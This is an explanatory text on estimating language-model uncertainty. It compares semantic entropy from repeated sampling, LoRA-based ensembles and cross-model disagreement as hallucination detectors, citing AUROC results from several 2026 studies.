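Many users have only one language model, so they ask it the same question several times and treat variation among the answers as uncertainty. The weights are the same each time and only the random choice of words changes, so these answers are not draws from a posterior over weights. A model asked to pick heads or tails may vary its answer even though neither answer is wrong, and a model that has learned a wrong date may repeat it every time. More samples estimate this model's distribution over answers more accurately, but they can't show whether another model trained on the same data would have answered differently.

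Variation among sampled answers can still predict errors if the model's probabilities are calibrated. A common measure of this variation is *semantic entropy*, $-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$, where $p_c$ is the share of sampled answers with meaning $c$. Ten answers with one meaning score 0, and a split of seven to three scores 0.61. The AUROC here is the probability that a random wrong answer has a higher score than a random correct one. Two papers from 2026, *Embedding Semantic Entropy* and *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, report this AUROC for some of the same datasets.

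| Questions | *Embedding Semantic Entropy* | *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint* |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| SQuAD (reading passages) | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Natural Questions (web searches) | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 0.84 | 0.57 |

On the biomedical questions, the signal is good in one paper and barely better than chance in the other. AUROC can depend on the model, the prompt and how answers are graded, so a published value is a poor substitute for testing the signal on one's own system.

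Some studies report better error prediction. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), semantic entropy predicted errors on TriviaQA with an AUROC of roughly 0.8 to 0.9, depending on the model. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that write out long reasoning before they answer, and measured confidence as the share of samples that agreed with the most common answer. With eight samples, the AUROC averaged 0.79 in mathematics, 0.76 in other sciences and 0.71 in the humanities. Averaging this share with the model's stated confidence raised the figures to 0.88, 0.82 and 0.77. Two samples combined with stated confidence gave better results than eight samples alone.

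The advantage in mathematics may come from developers training these models heavily on problems with checkable answers. In law, agreement among eight samples reached only 0.67. All three models had 30 billion parameters or fewer, so the largest current models could behave differently.

Sampling several answers is least effective at detecting errors where a model has learned a falsehood. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), semantic entropy from five samples had an AUROC of only 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Rewording the question doesn't help much. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) finds that most errors on TruthfulQA persist across prompts, while errors on a medical benchmark look more like guesses. *HACK* (2025) finds that false answers given with high certainty recur across prompts more than other false answers do.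 Even on ordinary reading questions, Llama-3-8B gave identical answers in all ten samples for about 12% of its hallucinations, according to *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026). A score based only on variation between samples can't distinguish those answers from correct ones that the model also repeats every time.

### Fine-tuned copies and separately trained models

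Varying the weights would come closer to a posterior. Fine-tuning several copies of one model with LoRA does this with little compute, because LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones frozen. But the copies all keep what the model learned before they separated. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues started groups of models from one partly trained model and continued training each with the data in a different order. The later the models separated, the less they disagreed, and the decline followed a power law. LoRA copies separate only after pretraining has finished, so their disagreement is weak evidence about errors that come from pretraining.

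*Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) tests a LoRA-based uncertainty method called C-LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B. After fine-tuning on school science questions, the model answered 87% of similar questions correctly, with a calibration error of 6.5 percentage points. On two other sets of science questions, the calibration error stayed between 5 and 8 points. On chemistry and physics questions further from the training data, accuracy fell to 46% and 40%, and the calibration error rose to 26 and 30 points. The method's confidence could still rank answers usefully.

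Models from different developers give more independent answers. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) compared ten samples from one model with two samples from each of five models, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters. To score an answer, they measured how far the model's samples differed in meaning from those of the whole group. This raised the average AUROC on all ten tasks, by as much as 0.15 on questions that require combining several facts. It helped most when a model's own answers were most consistent, because the wrong answers then differed more from other models' answers than the correct ones did.

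The method works when a question has one correct answer and models that miss it give different wrong answers. It helped little on tasks with many valid answers, where disagreement doesn't imply error. It also can't detect a mistake that all the models share. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
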